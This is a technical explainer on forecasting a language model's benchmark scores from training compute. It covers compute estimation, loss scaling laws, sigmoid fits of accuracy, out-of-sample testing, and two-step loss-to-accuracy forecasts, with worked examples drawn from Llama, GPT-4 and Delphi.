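# Forecasting a new language model's benchmark scores from training compute and observational scaling laws

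## What is forecast, from what inputs, and how a forecast is tested

Benchmark forecasting means estimating how a language model will score on a test before anyone has given it the test, and often before the model exists. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which researchers use to compare models. Forecasters start from information they can get earlier or more easily than the score, such as the amount of computation used in training.

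Suppose a developer wants to forecast how a model trained with 10^25 arithmetic operations will score on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The score is the model's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%, and the score will almost certainly fall between 25% and 100%. A forecast is useful only if it narrows that range considerably.

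Developers want to forecast a model's benchmark scores before training it because training is expensive and they want to avoid repeating it. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) reports outside estimates of hundreds of millions to a billion dollars to train a leading model.

The question is also ambiguous. "The model" could mean the base model, which has only been pre-trained on raw text, or the finished model after post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and reason. "Will score" could refer to a typical model with that much compute or to the best one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predict roughly how an average model will perform. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*,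 predict the performance of the best known model at a given date or level of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score a developer can expect to reach with high probability, after post-training, from a fixed pre-training budget. Because these targets differ, three sound forecasts for the same 10^25 FLOP run could differ by many points.

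### Counting the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Two quantities largely determine it. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training consists of adjusting them. The tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model reads while this happens. With N parameters and D tokens, the usual estimate is

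C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains. The model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then works out how each parameter should change (the backward pass), which takes about four.

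Llama-2 7B makes a good worked example, since forecasters use it constantly as a reference point. It is the smallest of the models that Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, introduced, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The planned run of 10^25 FLOP is about 119 times larger. That much compute could, for example, train a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens. The run would be large but not a record. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had listed 33 models that it estimated at or above 10^25 FLOP, including xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities".

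The formula is an approximation that ignores the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text, which rarely matters much. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report that the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the active parameters.

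A forecaster who knows the hardware but not the model can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate within 30%, which is usually accurate enough for forecasting too. Forecasts use the logarithm of compute, and a 30% overestimate is only about a ninth of the distance from one power of ten to the next on that scale.

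### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

One thing does fall predictably as compute grows, and that is the pre-training loss. At each token the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard form:

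L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is a level that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to training runs. When the loss minus L∞ is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line with slope −α. The slope is shallow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the study that established the pattern for language models, put the exponent at about 0.054, using a version of the formula without L∞. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.054), or 0.88, a cut of 12%. Going from Llama-2 7B to the 10^25 run would cut it by about 23%. Other training set-ups give different slopes, so the line applies only to runs similar to those it was fitted to.

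A developer can therefore predict the loss of a large training run fairly well. But the goal is to forecast benchmark scores, and predicting an MMLU score from the loss is harder.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem step by step on multiple-choice tests. The scoring software takes the probability the model gives to each listed answer, rescales these so they add up to one, and marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share. The outcome therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. Its loss on that answer is the same however the other 0.6 is divided, but it scores a point if three wrong options get 0.2 each and nothing if one wrong option gets all 0.6.

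On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues checked how closely each question's result followed compute across the models of a family. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When they rescaled the probabilities to the listed options, that share fell to 40%, and marking answers simply right or wrong lowered it further. They argue that these departures from the compute trend don't cancel out over hundreds of questions, because the right-or-wrong step is not linear. A shift of probability from one wrong answer to another can change whether a question is marked right, or it can have no effect.

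On hard benchmarks, a small model may score no better than chance while its loss falls steadily, and accuracy starts to improve only once the loss drops below some level. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) cites earlier work for this pattern. If all of a developer's small models score at chance, their accuracies give no trend to extrapolate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) avoids this problem on GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and HumanEval (programming) by measuring the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. This loss is informative even for small models, but the forecaster must still convert it into a benchmark score.

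Loss does not always convert predictably into task performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what small training runs can reveal, reports that loss does correspond to capability across model sizes and architectures as long as the pre-training data stays the same. Developers can meet that condition in their own runs, but it usually can't be met when comparing models from different companies.

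### Who has which inputs

Loss is therefore mostly useful to insiders. Four other inputs are common, and they become available at different times and to different people.

| Input | When it exists | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | The developer; outsiders only if enough details are public |
| Release date | Before release, at least roughly | Everyone |
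| Smaller models of the same family | During development | The developer; outsiders if it releases them |
| Scores on other benchmarks | After training | The developer first, then outsiders with access to the model |

The developer is in a much better position to forecast because it can train a series of small models on the same data with nearly the same recipe and extend the trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts that OpenAI forecast a measure of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from runs with about a thousandth of the compute. The developer can also use snapshots from the large model's training run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fits curves to early snapshots and extends them to about four times the compute spent so far. All of these methods take compute. Stanford HAI describes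 a conventional forecasting exercise as thousands of smaller models answering tens of thousands of questions, and reports on a method that is equally accurate with as few as 50 well-chosen questions.

An outsider may not know even N and D. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of what developers disclose, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size. Without the size, an outsider can't calculate 6ND. Epoch AI estimates some of the missing figures from benchmark scores, which is reasonable for its purposes, but those estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores.

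Outsiders often forecast from a model's release date instead of its training compute. Pimpale and colleagues did this for their main forecasts because developers no longer publish training compute for most leading models. Release date doesn't cause higher scores, but it helps predict them because newer models tend to have both more compute and better training methods. It can't distinguish a small model from a huge one released on the same day, so forecasters use it to predict the score of the best model available at a given time.

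Scores on other benchmarks are the most informative of the four inputs for an outsider. Ruan and colleagues could use them even for GPT-4, whose training compute is not public. But a model that is still being planned has no scores yet, so a forecaster who knows only that it will be trained with 10^25 FLOP has to predict its scores on the other benchmarks first.

### Testing on models the rule has not seen

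To test a forecasting rule meaningfully, the forecaster fits it to some models and compares its forecasts with the scores of others, which is called an out-of-sample test. A good fit to existing scores doesn't show that the rule can predict new ones, because a curve with a few adjustable parameters can easily fit a few dozen models fairly well. Three versions of the out-of-sample test matter here, and they differ in what the forecaster holds out.

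One way to test a forecasting rule is to hold out the largest models. Ruan and colleagues fitted their rule to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B and tested it on 30 larger ones. This shows whether a rule fitted to small models also works for bigger ones, as it must to forecast the scores of a 10^25 FLOP model. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) repeated this kind of test with a series of compute limits and found that, for its models and benchmark, forecasts were useful if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. By that standard, the developer planning a 10^25 FLOP run would want test runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Llama-2 7B used.

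Testing a rule on larger models than those used to fit it can make the rule look more accurate than it is, because the two groups may include closely related models. In Ruan and colleagues' split, Llama-2 7B is used to fit the rule, and its larger versions, which have the same developer and a similar recipe, are among the test models. Ruan and colleagues had no compute figures for the proprietary models on their agent benchmarks, so they held out the top 10% by score instead. These tests provide very little evidence, because the test set was GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

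In a test by date, the forecaster fits the rule to earlier models and tests it on later ones. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting to all the earlier groups. This is closer to real forecasting, since the later models may come from new developers with new data and methods. It may also reveal whether the relation between compute and scores is changing over time.

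Both designs depend on keeping the test results out of the fit, and leaks are easy to miss. Ruan and colleagues estimated missing benchmark scores using only the models in the fitting set. When Pimpale and colleagues tested a summary score built from several benchmarks, they left the benchmark they were predicting out of that score. Careful splitting can't fully prevent leaks, because researchers can already see how the later models scored when they choose the shape of the curve.

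In a **preregistered** test, researchers publish the forecast rule before the test models come out, so they cannot tune it to those models' results. Ruan and colleagues did this in May 2024, then collected 20 newer models up to 1 September, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B. The drawback is that researchers must wait for new models. Four months is long enough for some larger models to appear, but not for training methods to change much, so passing a test over that period is weaker evidence about a forecast two years ahead.

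### How large is the miss, and compared with what

The difference between a model's actual score and its forecast is the residual. Researchers often summarize many residuals with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared residual. If the residuals for three models are +4, −3 and +12 percentage points, the squares are 16, 9 and 144, their average is 56.3, and the RMSE is 7.5 points. This is higher than the average error ignoring sign, 6.3 points, because squaring gives the largest error more weight. RMSE therefore suits a developer who can tolerate a few small errors but not a large one.

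Papers report forecast error in different units. Many put scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so an RMSE of 0.082 means 8.2 points. Ruan and colleagues report mean squared error without taking the root, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to an RMSE of 10 points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations* measures relative error in the negative logarithm of the success rate, which can't be converted to points without knowing the rate. RMSE also doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low. A rule that is always 5 points too low has the same RMSE as one that misses by 5 points in either direction, although the first is much easier to fix.

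Even a correctly translated RMSE counts in a forecasting method's favour only if it is lower than the RMSE of a simple baseline, such as assuming no change. Suppose the best existing model scores 80%, a forecaster predicts 88% for the next one, and it scores 84%. The forecast misses by 4 points, but so does predicting another 80%, which takes no compute figures or curve fitting. Ruan and colleagues compare their method with prediction from training compute or model size alone, which is a tougher standard than assuming no change.

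The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues shows that a close fit to existing data does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Predicting scores directly from compute gave a root-mean-square error of 11.9 points. Another method used compute to predict each model's Elo rating, a measure of how often people prefer its answers to those of other models, and then used the rating to predict the benchmark score. A straight line accounted for more than 91% of the variation in ratings in the data used to fit it, yet the error in the final scores was 19.7 points. When the forecasts started from release date instead, adding the rating step reduced the error from 12.5 points to 9.5, and using a summary of other benchmark scores in place of the rating reduced it to 8.2. The backtest covered only the leading models in each period, so these averages rest on few data points, and the gap between 9.5 and 8.2 is too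 small to settle which method is better.

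## Fitting an S-shaped curve of accuracy against training compute

The most direct forecast goes straight from compute to score. The forecaster plots the accuracy of existing models against their training compute, fits a curve to the points and extends it to the planned model:

1. Collect models with a known training compute C and a known accuracy y on the benchmark, measured with the same prompts and scoring rules.
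2. Take the logarithm of each model's compute. Llama-2 7B's 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP becomes 22.92, and the planned 10^25 run becomes 25.
3. Choose a floor and a ceiling, the lowest and highest accuracies the curve can reach.
4. Find the two numbers a and b that bring the curve below closest to the data.
5. Put the planned model's log10 C into the curve and read off the accuracy.

The curve is

y = floor + (ceiling − floor) × sigmoid(a + b × log10 C)

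where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at x = 0. Accuracy is halfway between floor and ceiling when log10 C equals −a/b, which is the curve's midpoint and also its steepest part. The slope b sets how fast accuracy climbs, and for a given b, changing a slides the whole curve left or right.

The formula is easier to use when rearranged. Divide the progress a model has made above the floor by the distance it still has to go, (y − floor)/(ceiling − y), and call the result the odds. Then

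ln(odds) = a + b × log10 C

The left side is the logit, which turns the S-curve into a straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by e^b.

Accuracy needs a bounded curve because it can't exceed 100%. On a log scale of compute, a straight line through 30% at 10^22 FLOP and 50% at 10^23 reaches 90% at 10^25 and 110% at 10^26, whereas an S-curve flattens before it passes 100%. The same reasoning applies to compute used for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a sigmoid to the share of problems a model solves as this training continues.

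### Two scores, two floors

Both columns show forecasts of accuracy at 10^24 FLOP from those two scores, 0.30 at 10^22 FLOP and 0.50 at 10^23. The ceiling is 1 in both, and only the floor differs.

| Step | Floor 0 | Floor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds at 10^22 | 0.30/0.70 = 0.429 | 0.05/0.70 = 0.071 |
| Odds at 10^23 | 0.50/0.50 = 1 | 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 |
| Growth in odds per tenfold compute | 2.33 | 7 |
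| b (natural logarithm of the growth) | 0.847 | 1.946 |
| a | −19.49 | −45.45 |
| Odds at 10^24 | 2.33 | 3.5 |
| Sigmoid at 10^24, odds/(1 + odds) | 0.70 | 0.778 |
| Forecast accuracy at 10^24 | 0.70 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.778 = 0.83 |

Changing only the curve's floor changes the forecast by 13 points. If random guessing gives 25% accuracy, the smaller model is only 5 points better than chance and the larger one is 25 points better, so the curve has to be much steeper to pass through both scores.

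The sensible floor is 0.25 for MMLU and close to 0 for a test where the model must write out its own answer. A forecaster can also measure the floor. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, researchers at Apple trained ten tiny models, each with less than 10^17 FLOP, and used their average score as the floor. The ceiling is harder to choose because faulty questions can make a score of 100% unattainable.

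With the right floor, scores just above it strongly affect the forecast, even though they are mostly noise. Suppose the smaller model had scored 0.28 or 0.32 instead of 0.30. The forecast would be 0.72 or 0.68 with a floor of 0, and 0.89 or 0.78 with a floor of 0.25. On a 250-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 30% has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a two-point error is common. A score below the floor has no logit. The Apple researchers dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, and the fits in the reinforcement learning study were also more stable without the lowest-compute points.

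The sigmoid isn't the only S-shaped curve, either. The Apple team used a different one:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and A and α are fitted. This curve, fitted through the same two points with the same floor of 0.25, gives 0.73 at 10^24 instead of 0.83. Two points are too few to show which shape is right. The Apple formula did well when fitted to many more points from a single training recipe, with runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. It predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute with an average error of 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks. Its error was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. A more flexible curve with six parameters had an average error of 2.5 points but did better on half of the benchmarks, so even this test is not strong evidence for either shape.

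### Single tasks and averages

Lukas Finnveden made an early forecast of this kind in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), using the eight sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. All eight were trained on 300 billion tokens, which was more than was efficient for the small ones. The extra data made the small models unusually good for their size, so plotting accuracy against size would have understated the gain from scaling up. Finnveden instead plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the pre-training loss and used a published scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach each loss.

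Finnveden first rescaled each score to run from chance performance to an estimated maximum, then fitted straight lines and sigmoids. Finnveden considered the sigmoids the more sensible median guess, though more likely to be too low than too high. Near-optimal performance on these benchmarks appeared to require at least 1,000 times more compute.

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) fitted accuracy directly to compute, after correcting the compute for overtraining, and pooled models from different families. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that Owen found a sigmoid related scale to score most accurately and straight lines did poorly. Pimpale and colleagues report that Owen also found average performance predictable on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 varied tasks, but not performance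 on individual tasks.

Kearns fitted sigmoid curves of score against model size for 19 tasks from a hard subset of BIG-Bench, using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The curve explained 52% of the variation in scores on the best-fitting task and 12% on the worst, so the relation can be weak for a single task. Compute might have predicted scores somewhat better than size, since two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text.

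Averaging helps partly because it reduces sampling noise. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.2 points on a 250-question task and 0.7 points on the average of 19 such tasks. Averaging also smooths out sudden jumps. In Finnveden's data, the arithmetic and word-unscrambling tasks showed no progress in the smaller models and then improved fast. A curve fitted only to models below such a jump will not predict it. If ten tasks jump at ten different levels of compute, their average climbs in ten small steps, which a smooth curve fits quite well.

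Averaging over more tasks reduces the error only up to a point, because some models are better than their size suggests at nearly everything. After Kearns subtracted the size trend from each task, the residuals on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.48. Averaging 19 tasks would shrink the typical residual by 77% if the residuals were independent, but by only about 29% if every pair had a correlation of 0.48. The 29% is a rough figure because it treats Kearns's rank correlations as ordinary ones and assumes equally large residuals on every task. Most of the remaining error is shared across a model's tasks, so adding more tasks will not remove it.

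The forecaster also has to decide how to weight the benchmarks in the average. Finnveden's data had ten arithmetic benchmarks, compared with about 4.5 in a typical category. Arithmetic accuracy rose sharply at the end of the curve, which made a plain average over all benchmarks do the same. Averaging within each category before averaging across categories removed most of that acceleration. Even a good forecast of the average may be of little use to a developer who wants to know about one particular skill.

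### Data that stop short of the midpoint

Finnveden warned that with noisy data it is hard to tell when an S-curve will bend unless many of the points lie beyond the bend. The algebra shows why. When a + b × log10 C is well below zero, sigmoid(x) is almost the same as e^x, and the curve becomes

y ≈ floor + (ceiling − floor) × e^a × e^(b × log10 C)

The ceiling and a now appear only in the product (ceiling − floor) × e^a. With a floor of 0, halving the ceiling and doubling e^a gives the same curve in this region, so the data fit a ceiling of 50% as well as one of 100%. They show how fast accuracy is starting to rise, but almost nothing about where it will slow down. Fixing the ceiling in advance removes the ambiguity, but the forecast then depends on a value that hasn't been tested against the data.

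*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Delphi, a family of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the models score close to zero until about 10^22 FLOP, and the largest scores 25.9%. A sigmoid fitted to the three smallest models predicted too high a score for the larger ones. A sigmoid fitted to all models up to 10^20 FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low for the largest model, and extending the fit to models up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Although this last fit included data within a factor of ten of the largest model's compute, nearly all of its data were on the flat part of the curve.

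Their remedy is to make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. In one version, the model sees a worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half the words hidden, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scored above 7%, so even small models gave a usable trend. Van Adrichem and colleagues then fitted one curve to both compute and the amount of help:

y = max(F, L + (A − L) × sigmoid(β1 × log10 C + β2 × H + β3))

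H is the amount of help, A is the accuracy ceiling, and F and L let accuracy stay flat before it starts to rise. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary benchmark. In the most accurate version for Delphi, the help came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each word. A curve fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP then predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points.

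Across several model families and three mathematics and expert-knowledge benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. These benchmarks are hard to forecast with an ordinary sigmoid because the small models score near zero, so the gain would probably be smaller on an easier test. The forecaster must also run the models again instead of relying on published scores, and needs either worked solutions or a stronger model to help.

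### One family or many

A single family gives the cleanest trend, because its members share most of their recipe. It also gives very few points, typically three to five for openly released models, as Ruan and colleagues point out. Their data table allows a small test with Llama, the predecessor of Llama-2:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4.0 × 10^22 | 0.357 |
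| Llama 13B | 7.8 × 10^22 | 0.476 |
| Llama 30B | 2.7 × 10^23 | 0.585 |
| Llama 65B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 0.639 |

With the floor fixed at 0.25 and the ceiling at 1, a sigmoid fitted to only the two smallest models predicts an accuracy of 0.91 for the 65B model, which is 27 points too high. Adding the 30B model to the fit lowers the prediction to 0.70, only 6 points too high. The two smallest models differ by less than a factor of two in compute, so anything unusual about either one changes the slope of the whole curve. The training recipe also varies slightly, since the two larger models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the two smaller ones on 1 trillion.

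That 0.70 comes from least squares on the logits, which minimises the squared vertical distances from the straight line. Minimising the squared errors in accuracy instead gives 0.68. Near the floor or the ceiling, a small change in accuracy is a large change in the logit, so fitting on logits gives more weight to extreme scores, while fitting on accuracy gives more weight to the middle of the curve. Fitting on logits takes only ordinary linear regression, but fitting on accuracy is usually safer when some scores are close to chance, and it minimises the kind of error that most forecasters report. Ruan and colleagues fit on accuracy. Both methods estimate the score of a typical model. To estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of compute, the forecaster would fit a high quantile instead.

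Pooling many families solves the shortage of points, but brings in models that turn compute into accuracy at very different rates. Ruan and colleagues' table has several pairs with nearly equal compute:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Lower MMLU accuracy | Higher MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and 2.3 × 10^22 | Pythia-12B: 0.26 | Phi-2: 0.58 |
| 5.7 and 5.8 × 10^22 | GPT-NeoX-20B: 0.25 | Qwen1.5-4B: 0.57 |
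| 3.9 and 3.4 × 10^23 | BLOOM 176B: 0.31 | Qwen1.5-14B: 0.69 |

BLOOM, built by an international group of researchers, used slightly more training compute than Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B but scored 38.5 points lower. Any curve that rises with compute must predict at least as high a score for BLOOM as for Qwen1.5-14B, so its prediction for one or both models will be off by at least 19 points, whatever its floor, ceiling or fitting method.

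Part of the gap between BLOOM and Qwen1.5-14B comes from how the developers divided compute between model size and training data. BLOOM was trained on about 2 tokens per parameter and Qwen1.5-14B on about 290, while the loss for a given amount of compute is lowest at around 20. But this cannot explain the gap between GPT-NeoX-20B and Qwen1.5-4B, the pair above them in the table. GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on about 24 tokens per parameter, close to the ideal, and Qwen1.5-4B on 600, so GPT-NeoX-20B should have been the better model, yet it scored no better than guessing. The difference must come from something else in the training recipe, most likely the data.

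In the most extreme case, Microsoft's Phi-1.5 matched Llama-2 7B on MMLU (both scored 0.44) with about 1/72 of the training compute. Microsoft trained it on synthetic text, and Ruan and colleagues note that the compute figure doesn't include generating that text.

Because of differences like these, compute alone predicts scores only moderately well across families. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, a sigmoid from compute to score had a root-mean-square error of 10.2 points over all the later models, not just the leading ones, even after a correction for overtraining. Predicting from release date gave a larger error of 14.6 points.

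A developer with several well-spaced runs of its own should therefore fit its own family. The choice is less obvious for an outsider forecasting next year's models. Using a curve from one existing family means assuming that training methods won't change, so Pimpale and colleagues expect it to underestimate future scores. Fitting a pooled curve captures some past progress in methods but attributes all of it to compute. The forecast will be about right only if methods keep improving alongside compute as they did among the fitted models.

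## Forecasting within one training recipe by way of loss

A developer that has trained several small models with one recipe can measure each model's answer loss as well as its accuracy. To do this, it shows the model a benchmark question followed by the correct answer, records the probability p the model gives to each token of that answer, and averages −ln(p) over those tokens. Pre-training loss is the same kind of average, but over general text. Answer loss can improve while accuracy stays the same. If the probability a small model gives to the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still get the question wrong, but its loss on that answer halves.

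The developer can therefore forecast accuracy in two steps. It first fits a curve from training compute to answer loss:

loss(C) = E + A × (C/C0)^(−α)

This is the pre-training loss formula again, with E in place of L∞ and with compute measured in multiples of a reference amount, C0. The developer then fits a sigmoid from answer loss to accuracy:

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) × sigmoid(b − s × loss)

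Here s is positive, so accuracy rises as the loss falls. To get a forecast, the developer puts the planned compute into the loss formula and the resulting loss into the accuracy formula. With the made-up values E = 0.5, A = 1.5, α = 0.1, C0 = 10^18, s = 4, b = 4, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the numbers look like this:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Answer loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
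| 10^20 | 1.45 | 0.14 |
| 10^21 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

The accuracy forecast is sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss. If the 10^21 model's loss is 1.30 instead of the predicted 1.25, its accuracy will be 0.23, so a 4% error in the loss produces a 4-point error in accuracy. The effect is largest at the sigmoid's midpoint.

### A forecast for 22 tasks

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made such a forecast for an architecture that gains layers partway through training. They used CORE, a suite of 22 tasks that includes science questions, reading comprehension and trivia. CORE rescales each task's accuracy to put chance at 0 and a perfect score at 1, then averages the results, so a score of 0.38 doesn't mean that 38% of answers were right.

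The data came from 15 small models, eight with a standard architecture and seven with the growing one. The largest was trained with a little over 10^20 FLOP. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate compute-to-loss curve for each task and architecture. To predict accuracy from loss, they fitted one sigmoid per task and used it for both architectures, which assumes that a given answer loss corresponds to the same accuracy in both.

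They fitted these curves for only 17 of the 22 tasks. They kept a task only if the largest standard model in an earlier series beat chance by at least 2 points and accuracy mostly rose with the amount of training. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, failed both tests, and the largest model scored 4.6 points below chance on it. They estimated the full CORE score by multiplying the 17-task average by 0.869, a factor fitted on the same 15 models. If the models had scored zero on all five dropped tasks, the factor would have been 17/22, or 0.773. The higher fitted value implies that their average score on those five tasks was about 42% of their average on the other 17.

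Chen and colleagues tested the forecast on a model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about eight times the largest amount used in the fit. The forecast was 0.3837 and the model scored 0.3865, a residual of 0.0028. Changing the worked examples in the prompt moves the score by about half that much (a standard deviation of 0.0015). They had chosen the size of the run to match an older model, GPT-3 13B, with an estimated CORE score of 0.3852, so the forecast was accurate enough to plan with. However, they tested only one model. Errors on individual tasks can also cancel in an average of 22, so forecasts for single tasks may have been considerably worse.

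### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI had forecast across a much wider gap three years earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, using models with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. For HumanEval, where models write short Python functions, the smaller models had at most 1/1,000 of the compute. OpenAI fitted

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

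where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. This goes straight from compute to a measure of success, without a loss step. OpenAI recorded the forecasts before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

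This was not a forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval score, for two reasons. First, OpenAI included only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Second, the average of the logarithms doesn't determine the average pass rate. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an average pass rate of 50%, and a model that solves both 30% of the time has an average of 30%, but the average of the logarithms is the same for both models.

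According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Meta's forecasts for Llama 3 first related compute to the loss on the correct choice in multiple-choice tests, then used a sigmoid to convert that loss to accuracy. Chen and colleagues built their CORE forecast on this method.

### One step or two

The Apple researchers who wrote that account think the loss step does more harm than good. They fitted both kinds of forecast to the same small runs and tested them on larger ones:

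| Forecast | Average error on larger runs (points) | Share of variation explained in the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law for −ln(accuracy) | 1.5 | 98.6% |
| Direct, six-parameter curve | 2.0 | 99.3% |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 94.3% |
| Two steps, sigmoid from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 97.4% |

They blame compounding, since an error in the forecast loss carries over into the accuracy forecast. That is probably part of the cause, but the two-step curves also fitted the small runs less closely on average, so the shape of the loss-to-accuracy curve may contribute too. The success on CORE doesn't contradict this result, because the Apple figures average the errors on separate benchmarks, so a forecast that is too high can't offset one that is too low.

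For a benchmark on which the small models already score well above chance, the direct fit looks like the better choice. It is simpler, and it also suits programming tests, where many different programs are correct and there is no single answer on which to measure the loss. The Apple researchers also extended it to models trained on more or less data for their size:

−ln(Q) = A/N^α + B/D^β

Q is again the rescaled accuracy, N the parameter count and D the number of training tokens. The average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs that were either larger or had the highest ratio of tokens to parameters. A developer can use this version to compare a small overtrained model with a larger one at the same compute.

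None of these curves applies to a different data mixture. A quarter of the training data in the main experiments was code and mathematics. When the researchers trained a second series of models on C4, a collection of web text, those models scored at chance on the code and mathematics benchmarks.

### When the small models score at chance

Small models that score at chance give no usable trend because sampling noise is larger than the effect of the little they have learned. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. Its expected score is 25.75%, only 0.75 points above guessing, while the standard error on a 250-question test is about 2.8 points. The test would need more than 13,000 questions for the gain to be twice the standard error. If a line is fitted to three or four such models, the size and even the direction of its slope will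 mostly be luck.

The Delphi models show why answer loss isn't enough to forecast benchmark accuracy. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that a preregistered forecast of the largest run's loss was within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. But when van Adrichem and colleagues used the two-step method to forecast GSM8K accuracy from the small Delphi models alone, it predicted a score of essentially zero, which was 16 to 24 points too low. The small models all score near zero, so the sigmoid from loss to accuracy is fitted to a flat set of points that doesn't show the loss at which accuracy starts to rise.

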